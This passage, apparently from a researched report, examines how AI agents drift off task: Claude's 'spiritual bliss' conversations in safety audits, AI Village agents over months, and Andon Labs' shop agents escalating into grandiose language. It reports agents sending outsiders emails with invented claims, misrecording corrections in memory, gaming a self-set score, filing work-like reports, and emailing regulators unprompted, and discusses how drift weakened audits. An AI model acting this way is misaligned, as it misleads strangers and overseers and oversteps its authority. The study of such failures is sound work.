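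A more serious problem is that the chance of drifting was probably not constant. If Bowman's account is right, it was close to zero while the auditor was working and much higher afterwards. The 100-turn audits support this. If the chance were constant, about 24% of them would have drifted by the end, but according to Anthropic the longer runs "generally" led to spiritual and grateful behaviour. That word is imprecise, but it suggests a share higher than 24%.

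Drift could have become more likely in later turns because the models were idle, or because their own warm, reflective text had built up in the context window. If idleness was the cause, an agent with 500 turns of real work is safe from drift until the work runs out. If the build-up of text was the cause, every extra turn makes drift more likely, even when the job is unfinished. The audits cannot separate the two causes because, by the late turns, the models were idle and this text had already accumulated.

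Differences between scenarios would lower the estimate. An instruction to talk freely as AI systems is more likely to lead to this sort of conversation than one about falsified accounts. In the extreme case, if 13% of the scenarios always drifted and the rest never did, the share after 500 turns would still be 13%. A working agent also gets stock counts and error messages from outside, whereas an audit target sees only what the auditor writes. The 75% figure assumes that the tests resemble a long job and that the risk never changes. There is good reason to doubt both assumptions, so the figure is not a forecast for Claude Opus 4 at work.

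### How often it happened with real users

Anthropic also had data on people. It sampled 250,000 transcripts from early testing of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4 and searched them with Clio, a tool that sorts conversations without exposing the users' identities. Anthropic reports that 1,787 conversations, or 0.71%, showed signs of extreme happiness or joy in Claude's messages. Clio grouped these by apparent cause, and one group, which held 3.87% of them, consisted of excited exchanges about consciousness and the nature of reality:

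1,787 × 0.0387 ≈ 69 conversations, and 69 ÷ 250,000 ≈ 0.03%.

That is about one conversation in 3,600, a rate more than 400 times lower than the 13% in the audits.

The comparison is rough, with errors in both directions. Fish told 80,000 Hours that the search picked up even weak signs of distress but set a higher bar for happiness, because Claude is usually so cheerful that a low bar would have caught too much noise. The search could therefore have missed milder spiritual talk, as well as the quiet late phase, since blank space doesn't look like extreme joy. Similar conversations may also have ended up in other groups.

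However, nothing indicates that any of the 69 conversations involved drift. If a user opens by asking about machine consciousness and the model answers enthusiastically, it has stayed on topic. The count is also of whole conversations, and short ones leave little time for drift. It shows that the behaviour was rare in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about an agent that runs overnight.

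### Why the talk turned spiritual

The most widely discussed explanation is that a small bias grows through repetition. Scott Alexander presents it in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten, by comparison with image generation. If someone asks ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then to copy its own copy hundreds of times, the people in the picture end up as caricatures of black people. Alexander suspects a slight bias towards ethnic diversity, too small to notice in one picture but added again with each copy. Similarly, a slight bias towards spiritual subjects would not show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it could take over a conversation in which two copies of Claude respond only to each other.

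If each reply were 5% more effusive than the one before, the tone would be about eleven times as strong after 50 replies. Bowman told Asterisk that the explanation "feels about right".

The interviewer, Clara Collier, raised a good objection in the same conversation. If each model exaggerates the other's last message, the exchange should become more and more manic, but instead it calms down. Bowman and Fish agree that the talk moves through distinct phases, from sensible discussion of consciousness to speculation, then manic joy, and finally near-silence. If the models were only reinforcing each other, a philosophical discussion should just become more deeply philosophical. Bowman had also tried to steer some audits towards apocalyptic prophecy, another genre of Claude output known from the internet, and got almost none. If repetition amplified any initial push, those instructions should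 have worked.

The argument could still work if something other than excitement is growing. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* suggests simplicity as one candidate, because as the two positions converge, less remains to be said and each message can be simpler than the last. This would explain the silence at the end, but it fits the manic phase less well, because the models wrote more and more during it.

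Amplification also needs an initial bias, which Alexander attributes to Claude's trained character. In his view, language models imitate kinds of people, so a model trained to have one trait also picks up others that usually accompany it. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the character in human writing who best fits that description is "kind of a hippie". *The "Spiritual Bliss Attractor"* (Felton, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah, who offers a simpler explanation that the training text, or what the models extracted from it, is biased towards this way of talking.

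Later evidence makes it hard to explain the behavior by Claude's character alone. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, models from three other developers also reached the blissful state, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. The paper concludes that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue and not the traits of a particular model, but that is too strong, since all seven models had the same kind of dialogue. Perhaps several companies have unintentionally trained similar characters. The newer models may also have learned from the Claude transcripts that spread online in 2025, although Felton describes a June 2025 preprint that reports similar patterns in the older GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

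Fish's explanation also includes mutual agreement. Claude tends to affirm whoever it is talking to, normally a person with different aims who eventually changes the subject or disagrees. A second Claude shares its interests and affirms it in return, so neither model redirects the conversation. The forum post also proposes that the two models drift towards statements that neither can contradict. "Everything is one", for example, is hard to dispute and gives the other model nothing to correct.

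But the audits started with one model trying to trap the other, not with agreement. Assigning models to disagree doesn't seem to prevent convergence in general, either. In Ko and Geiping's self-debates, two copies of a model converged even though they had to take opposite sides, and much the same happened when both were neutral. This is only indirect evidence, because Ko and Geiping measured style and content, not mysticism. Agreeableness also fails to predict which models turn spiritual. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy for its partners to influence in the debates, yet it is one of the models that mostly avoid the blissful state.

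Another possibility raised in the forum post is that the models prefer this state and steer towards it. Claude spoke warmly of the transcripts when Anthropic showed them to it, but that does not show that it had sought to produce them. The copies that could leave generally did so before the bliss began, which counts against a preference. Anthropic's tests of which tasks Claude chooses also count against one, since a guide to building a cheap water filter was among the highest-rated tasks.

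These explanations mostly complement each other. Training could supply the tendency, and amplification and agreement could let it grow unchecked between two models. Nobody has explained why the models settle on this one subject so consistently. Fish had expected the free conversations to settle on various topics, and recalled that Claude had for a while seemed especially keen on oceanography. More usefully for people who run agents, Alexander and Bowman agree that the drift happens only when nothing else directs the conversation. Bowman says that a prompt steering the models towards something else is enough to prevent it.

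### What the drift did to the tests

In the published example, the drift seems to have cut a harmful plan short, or at least replaced it. It is not a safeguard, because Claude had already begun to lay out the criminal network and did not retract it or refuse to continue in the later verse. The digression shows only that Claude stopped for some reason other than refusal, so it is not evidence of how the model responds to harmful requests. Claude might have finished the plan first if the auditor had been more persistent.

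Some evidence suggests that models give safer answers after long conversations with themselves. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, several models responded safely to harmful requests more often after a 60-message dialogue, and the improvement was larger when the dialogue had reached the blissful state. However, the blissful and ordinary dialogues came largely from different models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, harmful requests also succeeded less often after a dialogue about arithmetic, so the mystical content may have contributed little.

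The drift didn't erase results the auditor had already obtained. The judge scored the whole interaction, so a dangerous plan at turn 10 remained in the record whatever Claude wrote at turn 50. But a mystical ending could have raised the score for bizarre behaviour, and a reader who saw only the average couldn't tell whether strange actions or mystical verse had raised it.

Anthropic says that extending its audits of Claude Opus 4 from the standard 32 turns to 100 did not reveal much additional concerning behaviour. But the longer runs generally turned to spirituality and gratitude, so the auditor may have tested nothing in many of the 68 extra turns and missed behaviour it would otherwise have found. The drift affected the standard audits less. The longer runs are weak evidence about how the model would behave under 100 turns of real pressure, which matters for judging an agent that may face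 manipulation for weeks.

If the auditor had finished its test, only some computing time was wasted. If it had given up early, the rest of the test was lost, although the auditor could in principle have rewound to the last useful turn and tried something else. Bowman still credits automated auditing with most of the team's most valuable evidence about the model, including cases in which the model set out to buy weapons-grade uranium on the dark web.

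Other failures in the audits were about as frequent and would have done an employer far more harm. Anthropic searched 414 audit transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, and counted 58 cases for Claude Opus 4. That is 14%, assuming 414 transcripts per model, as in the main scores. In one case, Claude was managing information for a simulated drug company, under instructions to act boldly in service of its values. It found evidence of fraud and emailed the regulators before its user could step in. A company could not recall such an email, though it could delete a page of unwanted verse. Anthropic warns that an agent might do the same on incomplete or misleading information.

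## AI Village since April 2025: what distracts agents that have weeks to work

AI Village is a public experiment that began in April 2025, and some of its agents have run for more than a year. By comparison, the longest audits of Claude Opus 4 ended after 100 turns. AI Digest, the charity project that runs the Village, gives agents from competing developers a goal, a chat room and internet access, then mostly watches. Anyone can read the chat, which makes it one of the longest public records of what agents do over weeks with little supervision.

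### Computers, a chat room and a memory file

Each agent has its own Linux computer and a Google account, and it works from screenshots. After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to add to its notes and starts a fresh session, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. The agent shortens the notes when they grow too long but keeps them when its goal changes, so a mistaken belief from one goal can persist into the next.

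Corrections have little weight in such a file. Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, gives the example of an agent that has noted 37 interface errors. It will record its next misclick as a 38th. If a person then explains that the interface is fine, the file will have one line with that explanation and 38 lines reporting errors.

The Village began with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. The daily running time rose to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. By the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, wrote *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* in 2026, the Village had 27 agents running eight hours a day. A lost day in late 2026 therefore meant eight lost hours, up from two in May 2025.

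A goal usually lasts between one and four weeks, and the organisers regularly give agents a week to choose their own. They typically send one to four steering messages a week, and sometimes hold back to see how far the agents will stray. Until the summer of 2025, viewers could also write in the chat. Claude models write the summaries on AI Digest's timeline and agent profiles, which carry a warning that they may be inaccurate.

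### Spreadsheets, an imaginary list and supposed bugs

Most of the known departures from assigned work were mundane. The times below come from the timeline, from Kozobarich, and from the organisers' account of the first nine months, Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

| Departure | When | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| All agents rely on a contact list that o3 invented | May–June 2025 | More than 8 hours for every agent |
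| o3 and GPT-5 work on spreadsheets instead of their goals | From mid-2025 | Weeks at a time, with no count of hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro believes it is trapped | June–July 2025 | Two weeks |
| Agents document bugs instead of debating | September 2025 | Part of a 15-hour week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops work early | No date given | 80 minutes on one day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reports attacks instead of playing a game | June 2026 | One week, or up to 20 hours |

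While the agents were working on a goal to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and the other agents agreed that it existed. They spent at least a sixth of the goal's running time, which was about 48 hours, on the list. Like Claudius's invented payment account, it sounded too ordinary to arouse suspicion. The agents still brought 23 people to a San Francisco park.

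o3's other habit was the spreadsheet. Tekofsky describes it adding 856 rows to a "master" sheet while it ignored prompts to work on the Village's goals. In August 2025, when the goal was to complete as many online games as possible, o3 spent the week scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet. Other OpenAI models have done similar things. In January 2026 the organisers asked the agents to elect a leader, and all the GPT agents went off to run an infrastructure team for the election, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a post from August 2026 that compares the Village with an incident involving OpenAI's own agents.

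In the first week of September 2025 the agents had to form teams and debate each other. They argued well about AI policy but struggled with the timing rules, then dropped the debates to document supposed faults in their computers, although Adam Binksmith, the Village's director, repeatedly told them to go back. They could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. Some of the bugs they did reproduce may not have been real either, because two agents can make the same wrong click.

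### Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help

Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed supposed bugs more dramatically than any other agent. In the summer of 2025 the agents were competing to sell merchandise from their own online shops. Gemini kept misclicking, recorded each failure as a fault in the system, and came to expect more faults. On 9 July it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Carrigan reproduces part of the text in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*. In it, Gemini blames "a series of catastrophic system failures" and asks AI Digest's staff for help. Gemini never listed a product. Claude Opus 4 won the contest with a profit of $126.

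Gemini used the language of captivity in its plea, but it wanted a working browser so that it could keep running its shop. This makes the plea a case of escalation around a false belief, not spiritual drift. The belief had some basis, though. An editor's note in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* says that most of the bugs were Gemini's own mistakes, but that its terminal software did have a fault at one point.

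The belief returned in more severe forms. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a week in which Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other models in documenting 26 bugs, and a private vocabulary for failures, with terms such as "the Paperclip-Labyrinth". Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw the Claude agents, normally steady workers, stop attempting tasks because they came to believe the environment was broken. Both writers are volunteers and call their notes far from rigorous, but Tekofsky's review also reports that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers.

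By June 2026 Gemini had concluded that an intelligent adversary was operating through its computer. The agents' goal was to play games, but in the week before 22 June Gemini documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times and did not play its assigned text adventure once, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). It was also trying to install a censorship-resistant network to publish a manifesto, and it kept repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken". Out of context, the phrase could pass for a mantra from the blissful Claude conversations, but Gemini was using it to mean that it was still standing guard.

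### When the agents wrote philosophy

Agents in the Village do write philosophical and mystical text, mostly when they can choose what to do or have a goal loose enough to include it.

| Date | What the agents wrote | Goal at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 160 sentences of science fiction about portals and "fertile voids" | None (holiday) |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for a reader's philosophical comment | Start a Substack and join the blogosphere |
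| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 correspond with people about philosophy | Choose your own goal |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 52 essays on how groups of AIs fail | Free choice |
| May–June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 writes hundreds of thousands of "fragments" | For part of the time, "Surprise each other!" |
| December 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 publishes over 200 short essays | Maximize your own joy |

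The May 2025 story is the closest to the conversations between two copies of Claude, although four agents from three companies wrote it. The agents had finished a fundraiser and had a few days off. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, o3 proposed that they take turns adding sentences, and the story began with four digital friends who find a shimmering portal. By sentence 86, reality had become "a playground of simultaneous yes-and possibilities". The agents were past sentence 150 on the second day when Binksmith asked what they were up to and turned the conversation to their next goal, and they went along with it. That goal was to write a story, so this kind of invention became assigned work. Some of the vocabulary survived in Claude's outline, which was about a "Resonance Cartographer" in a city with "Prismatic Governance".

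This episode took no time from assigned work. The agents wasted more of the holiday struggling to share Google documents. They spent hours on this before Binksmith told them to stop making any.

Agents that are free to choose their work don't necessarily turn to philosophy. In a free week in October 2025, the agents made generative art, news digests and a bot that posted NASA pictures. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that in December the two Claude models chose philosophical correspondence, while DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cleared their inboxes, and the two Gemini models catalogued bugs. Opus 4.5 was pursuing the goal it had picked when it discussed consciousness with several people and other instances of Claude, and published a piece on different ways an AI's identity might be spread out or anchored.

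In the November case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was waiting for email replies on the 27th and announced that it would use the time to answer a reader's question about AI gullibility, which it described as its own domain of "consciousness and epistemology". Thirteen minutes later it told the others that the comment did not exist. The comment was actually on Claude Opus 4.5's blog. Opus had mentioned it in the chat, and Sonnet had mistaken Opus's message for one of its own. Answering readers was part of the assigned goal, so this was a mild identity confusion between two Claudes more than drift.

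The damage went beyond those thirteen minutes. Opus 4.5 believed the report, misread the blog's interface, and concluded that it had only imagined its earlier reply. It posted a second reply and then an essay about the supposed hallucination before a reader pointed out that both replies were there. Other agents had spent much of that week debugging code left over from October's poverty goal, which was unrelated to blogging or philosophy.

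Opus 4.5's fragments are harder to classify. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, it began writing these tiny reflections in late May 2026 and was producing thousands a day by 1 June. It marked milestones with the word "continuing" and wrote: "Continuing is not what I do. Continuing is what I am." The numbering eventually passed 845,000. For some of this time its goal was "Surprise each other!", and it hid a riddle in one of the fragments, so on a generous reading they could count as work. Its assigned goal when the fragments began is less clear. The fragments are about Opus's own existence, but a counter seems to have driven the writing, and much of it may be closer to a stuck loop than to contemplation.

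Opus then fell silent for 21 hours and called the silence a "monument". The Village ran four hours a day that month, so most of the silence may have been the scheduled twenty-hour break between sessions.

In November 2026, a message suggested that Google might be about to withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent wrote a farewell, then a note of thanks when the report proved wrong. This happened during a period set aside for the agents to reflect on their last goal, and an outside event had supplied the subject.

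None of these cases clearly shows an agent abandoning a concrete, unfinished job for mystical talk. This fits Alexander and Bowman's view that models drift into it when nothing else directs them.

### Better models, and a new way to lose the goal

Tekofsky's review reports a large improvement during 2025. Early agents got distracted within minutes or hours, while those from the end of the year stayed on task longer. GPT-5.2 had not retreated into spreadsheets or invented resources as o3 had, and Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8 matches and made 8 exhibits.

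Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November and GPT-5.2 joined later, so they had far less time to go wrong. The comparison covers weeks of their behaviour but months of o3's. Gemini 3 Pro was calmer than its predecessor but shared that model's theories about bugs.

The agents' mistakes about themselves also changed. In early 2025 some planned to attend their own events in person, much as Claudius had promised to deliver snacks. By the end of the year they more often assumed they were in a test. Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation", and during a chess game it seemed to believe a human was operating its computer and needed coffee.

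In spring 2026 the organisers repeated their first goal, raising money for charity. The agents collected $510, against nearly $2,000 the year before. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes most of the gap to the fact that fewer people were watching and nobody could join the chat to help. The agents also did much of their promotion among other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being given work.

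During the fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro also turned a sensible note into an existential one when it shortened its memory file. It had noticed that agents on these platforms were having circular conversations with themselves, and it had listed the threads to avoid. In the shortened version, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". The advice was still sound, since it kept Gemini out of pointless conversations.

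The typical failure in 2026 has been mass production. AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) describes an "expansion arms race" in which many agents, assigned to build interactive worlds, generated thousands of pages that no visitor could explore. From July to November, Claude Opus 4.8 was assigned to help every other agent reach its goal. It ended up mainly publishing 4,634 poems by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later wrote that its proxy "never drifted; the goal did", according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8*. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose goal was to build good relationships with outside agents, scored itself on those relationships and for about a week declined to congratulate almost anyone to protect its percentage score.

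The August 2026 post says that many agents have shown goal drift over time and singles out these last two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each was distracted from its assigned project by a long-running one of its own, rather than by mysticism, and each kept filing reports that looked like work.

The agents did the most harm to outsiders while on task. In the autumn of 2025, Claude agents promoting a benefits eligibility tool and a daily puzzle game tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses. Kozobarich traces one of the claims to a polite rejection from the charity Heifer International. The agents recorded the rejection as validation, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million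 potential beneficiaries. None of the philosophical essays written in the Village has misled strangers in this way. The organisers now require agents to ask permission before contacting anyone who has not written to them first.

### What brought agents back to work

A message from a person sometimes corrected an agent at once. On 9 December 2025, Binksmith explained that nearly all the reported bugs came from wrong inputs and that the Gemini models were especially prone to this mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been compiling an "Atlas of Friction", dropped the project as a waste of time. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When the attempt failed, according to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself, and it left Binksmith out. Its belief about the computer was now accurate, but its memory gave it no reason to trust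 the next correction.

The same sort of message had failed repeatedly in the debate week, and staff can be wrong. In August 2025 the agents could not find a spreadsheet for one of their projects. After so many false alarms, even people found it hard to tell whether the file was real, and the organisers concluded that it had never existed. The agents suspected the staff of gaslighting them. Tekofsky reports that the file did exist and that o3 had forgotten to name it. Kozobarich, apparently describing the same incident, calls the document a hallucination.

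The organisers removed o3 after it kept spreading invented information for months. Removing an agent protects the others, but it is a poor remedy for a company if only that agent knows how to finish its job. The Village added an automatic nudge for agents that merely stop working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed several nudges after it promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early.

The organisers twice asked the agents to give each other therapy. In a "therapy" week that began on 29 September 2025, the agents wrote a joint playbook and coached each other out of repetitive loops. According to AI Digest's timeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved more than 175 minutes of productive silence. But the following week the agents were again struggling with supposed platform bugs.

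In the second attempt, on 22 June 2026, the organisers asked the other agents to help just one agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while staying "true to what you think is logical and real". Fifteen agents took part. Some told Gemini that its adversary was imaginary, but Gemini kept looking for ways to dismantle its firewall. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 pressed it to run ordinary checks first. Gemini tested a download and simulated installing a program. Both worked, and it withdrew its theory. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that this breakthrough took nine minutes.

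The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. Gemini had accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at them, and it now blamed bugs instead of an enemy. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* adds that the retraction did not last long. In November, Gemini reported that the search function on a shared project was "completely broken", then admitted that its testing method was flawed.

Even so, the session suggests that other agents can be a useful check, which they had not been when they searched for o3's contact list. The helpers were newer models, the organisers had told them not to play along, and they could test the claim with a simple command. An agent that says "Continuing is what I am" would probably be harder to correct this way.

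### One village and one copy of each model

Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", meaning they show that a behaviour can happen but not how often. Each model has one persistent copy with one memory, so nobody knows whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have come to feel trapped. The agents also interfere with each other. When the organisers gave a few of the same goals to a single agent, it was typically about as effective as the whole Village.

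The setup probably exaggerates some failures, because agents in 2025 were bad at using a mouse, and a model that kept missing buttons might have done well with text commands. The harness itself seems adequate. The organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months in a harness based on Claude Code and noticed no major difference in competence, though they didn't formally measure it.

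The AI Village has no control group for its agents' reflective writing, and its organisers say they have more data than they can process. Controlled studies of idle agents, which began in September 2025, can vary the assignment and keep everything else the same. The organisers have released more than a year of transcripts, so a researcher could still count the philosophical passages agents wrote in free weeks and in assigned weeks.

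## August to December 2025: business agents that talked each other into grand and spiritual language

When agents in AI Village strayed from their assigned work, they mostly turned to spreadsheets and bug reports, and they wrote philosophy when they had little else to do. The agents that Andon Labs put in charge of real shops in 2025 had a business to run around the clock, but some of them still filled their business messages with talk of empires, apocalypses and eventually eternity.

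### Seven vending machines

By late August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Six models had run them, more than 500 people had used them, and sales had passed $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in to help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), published on 28 August, gives these figures and describes escalation as a tendency of many models.

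The agents' language grew more hyperbolic over time, as they read their own messages and each other's. It was often most extreme in messages between agents, while messages to customers were consistently shorter and more professional. After a customer suggested stocking gym memberships, an operations agent announced in capitals that it was acting at once, and forecast more than $500 a month at "zero risk". The manager agent repeated the forecast in its reply and called it an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION", although the research behind it had only just begun.

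In the gym exchange, the manager treated the forecast as settled and added a grander word. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated dialogues, hypothesizes that this kind of feedback loop makes small departures from a role grow as two models answer each other. A customer asking about the membership price might have interrupted the loop.

How an agent fails also depends on its model. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson compared how models failed when running the simulated vending business with the same harness. He said Anthropic's models became very emotional and sometimes "almost religious", while Google's Gemini models gave up. He conceded that the harness's repeated reminders to continue the mission may have contributed to the loops.

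### The "nuclear payment" crisis

In the clearest case of damage, customers of one shop wanted refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand, and for some time nobody on the staff replied. The manager agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a long passage of reasoning, which it timestamped 7:09 p.m. Its only plain facts were that task 442 was blocked and that more than 30 minutes had passed without a response. The agent also declared its "nuclear authority" permanently blocked, the payment system annihilated and the foundation of the empire destroyed.

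The agent wrote many passages like this during the crisis, along with notes and tasks in the same style, most of which were practically meaningless. Andon Labs found that in extreme cases, agents' sense of urgency becomes so great that they stop using their tools efficiently. A calmer agent could have told the customers about the delay, sent the staff one reminder and gone back to stocking the machine.

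The agent met an obstacle it could not remove, got no answer, and described the obstacle in ever stronger words, as in the Vending-Bench run that ended with a report to the FBI. The harness may have contributed, because it sends each agent a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions. *The Assistant Axis* found that demands for self-reflection drew chat models away from their usual assistant behaviour. Andon Labs does not report how long the refunds took, how many useless notes the agent wrote or what ended the crisis. The refunds had to wait for a person anyway, so the loss was whatever other work the agent neglected in the meantime.

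The manager wrote of empires, but Andon Labs saw no matching attempt to gain power, and in months of work neither of the two operations agents tried to overrule the manager. Andon Labs worries more about misunderstandings, which is reasonable if recipients can't easily tell whether a word like "nuclear" refers to something as minor as a late refund.

The largest mistake in the report happened in conversation with customers, during a "happy hour" when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By the agent's own count, it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 and taken in $40. It cancelled the orders only after someone questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance. The agent had called the Cybertruck's effect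 on the business "LEGENDARY". Because a model continues the text it is given, excited language may make it more likely to accept a bad deal, but a tendency to please customers could explain both the price and the tone.

### A manager for Claudius

Andon Labs anonymised its examples, but the manager in the refund crisis was probably Seymour Cash, the agent that managed Claudius in the second phase of Project Vend. Seymour's shop also had one manager and two other agents, and ran on Claude Sonnet 4 for part of the time. Seymour also liked to use the word "empire".

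Anthropic published its account of the second phase on 18 December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7, the model used in the first phase. Claudius received software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and tools for collecting payment in advance and setting itself reminders. It still had to ask a person before buying anything. The shop gained a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

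Andon Labs also split Claudius into several branches, because a single agent had to switch between about ten conversations. Backlund told Latent Space that each branch handled its own Slack thread and that the branches shared some memory. A separate agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise.

Seymour's job was to stop Claudius from giving the shop away. Petersson says the founders prompted Seymour "super hard" to be capitalistic and put profit first. Claudius organised a staff vote on the new manager's name, mistook it for an election to the post, and briefly recognised an employee as chief executive. As manager, Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents. Logan Graham of Anthropic told CBS News that the two also negotiated prices before making an employee an offer.

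In one of its more sober messages, Seymour, the agent in charge of the finances, praised a day's revenue of $408.75, forbade prices below a 50% margin and ended with the order to "Build the empire." It gave the quarter's target as $15,000, revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the gap as $12,287.25, but the correct gap was $12,350.80.

### How the nights ended in "eternal transcendence"

Seymour started out strict about the margin, but would grant an exception when Claudius answered that the customer was in a difficult situation. According to Backlund, the two kept talking until they largely agreed on whatever they were discussing. Sometimes they continued all night, and the founders woke to messages full of capital letters, emoji, and religious and existential language. The founders once grouped the agents' messages by similarity, and a language model labelled one of the groups with terms such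 as "religious", "existential" and "transcendence". They did not tell Latent Space how large that group was.

Anthropic published an excerpt from one of these exchanges. Seymour writes "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and announces an "ultimate final achievement". It says that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business has gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" of future sales on four continents. Claudius answers "PERFECT!", repeats the transcendence phrase several times, and lists "completion metrics" for duration, transformation, geography and documentation.

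The messages still have the form of a business report, with a headline, figures, ticked items and a subordinate's confirmation, but little of the business content remains. The duration and the $527 may be accurate, although the agents supplied both numbers themselves. The infinite pipeline is impossible. Seymour claims four continents, but the shop had machines on two at most, and Claudius changes the claim to "4 continents transcendent", which is meaningless. The $527, if real, comes to about $41 an hour, which is decent for an office fridge overnight.

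The agents are partly celebrating their own correspondence. Claudius ticks off phrases of praise that it attributes to Seymour, and its last metric is "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey". If those notes existed, Claudius could have picked up the language again whenever it read them. The refund crisis had also left behind a series of empty notes.

Both agents keep declaring the matter closed. Claudius sends an "ultimate final response and conclusion", then an "ultimate final confirmation". People would stop there, but each agent seems to have treated the other's farewell as another message to answer. The copies of Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's open-ended conversations had also kept talking after thanking each other when they had no way to leave.

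A footnote in Anthropic's account compares the episode to the spiritual bliss attractor. The published exchange fits that description only in part, because it contains nothing about consciousness, unity or silence, and the agents use "transcendence" as the next superlative after "excellence" and "empire". They kept escalating and turned to mystical words because they had run out of commercial ones. The founders' group of religious messages suggests that the agents came closer to spiritual drift on other nights.

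### What the talk cost

Anthropic says only that the chats happened "sometimes" and gives no figure for the work lost to them. Backlund complained that the agents were "burning tokens", meaning they ran up charges for text nobody needed.

Tangermann's *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos* describes a similar case, in which the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a startup called HurumoAI entirely with AI agents. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates. They used up $30 of credit before he shut them down, R&D World reports. At $15 an hour, a conversation of 12 hours and 47 minutes would cost roughly $190, or more than a third of $527 in revenue, though prices vary widely with the model and the length of the messages. Ratliff's agents were discussing an ordinary topic, so agents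 can waste money on talk even when it doesn't turn spiritual.

It is harder to judge how much the chats disrupted service. Claudius ran in branches, so one branch could discuss eternity while another took orders. But 3 a.m. in San Francisco is 11 a.m. in London, so once the London machine opened, the shop no longer had a quiet overnight period. Anthropic mentions no customer who went unserved because of the chats.

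Seymour's ordinary decisions did leave a measurable record.

| Measure | What happened after Seymour took over |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently | Seymour denied more than 100 and approved about eight times as many |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Overnight talk | No figure |

So Seymour approved more than 800 of these requests, or about 89%. The refunds and credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. The changes are given as numbers of cases, without sales totals, and the shop was growing, so some of the extra refunds may reflect more customers. Anthropic still concludes that the business may have started to make money despite its manager.

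The store's steady profits may have come after the worst of the grand and spiritual talk, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* suggests by its title that the two coincided. The article interprets Anthropic's chart as showing consistent weekly profits from October 2025 onward. Anthropic does not date the overnight chats, but Andon Labs was already describing a grandiose manager in August.

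The leniency and the mysticism may have had the same cause. Petersson hypothesizes that the models are still helpful assistants "deep down", whatever their instructions, and that they fall back into being agreeable when they talk to each other for hours and their own words crowd out outside information. An agreeable model would approve a refund for a customer with a sad story and answer "eternal transcendence" with "perfect". If that is right, the nightly messages did little direct harm but were a warning that the manager had stopped acting as a check. Nobody has published a test of whether Seymour approved more requests on the days after such nights.

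### Prompts, procedures and separate jobs

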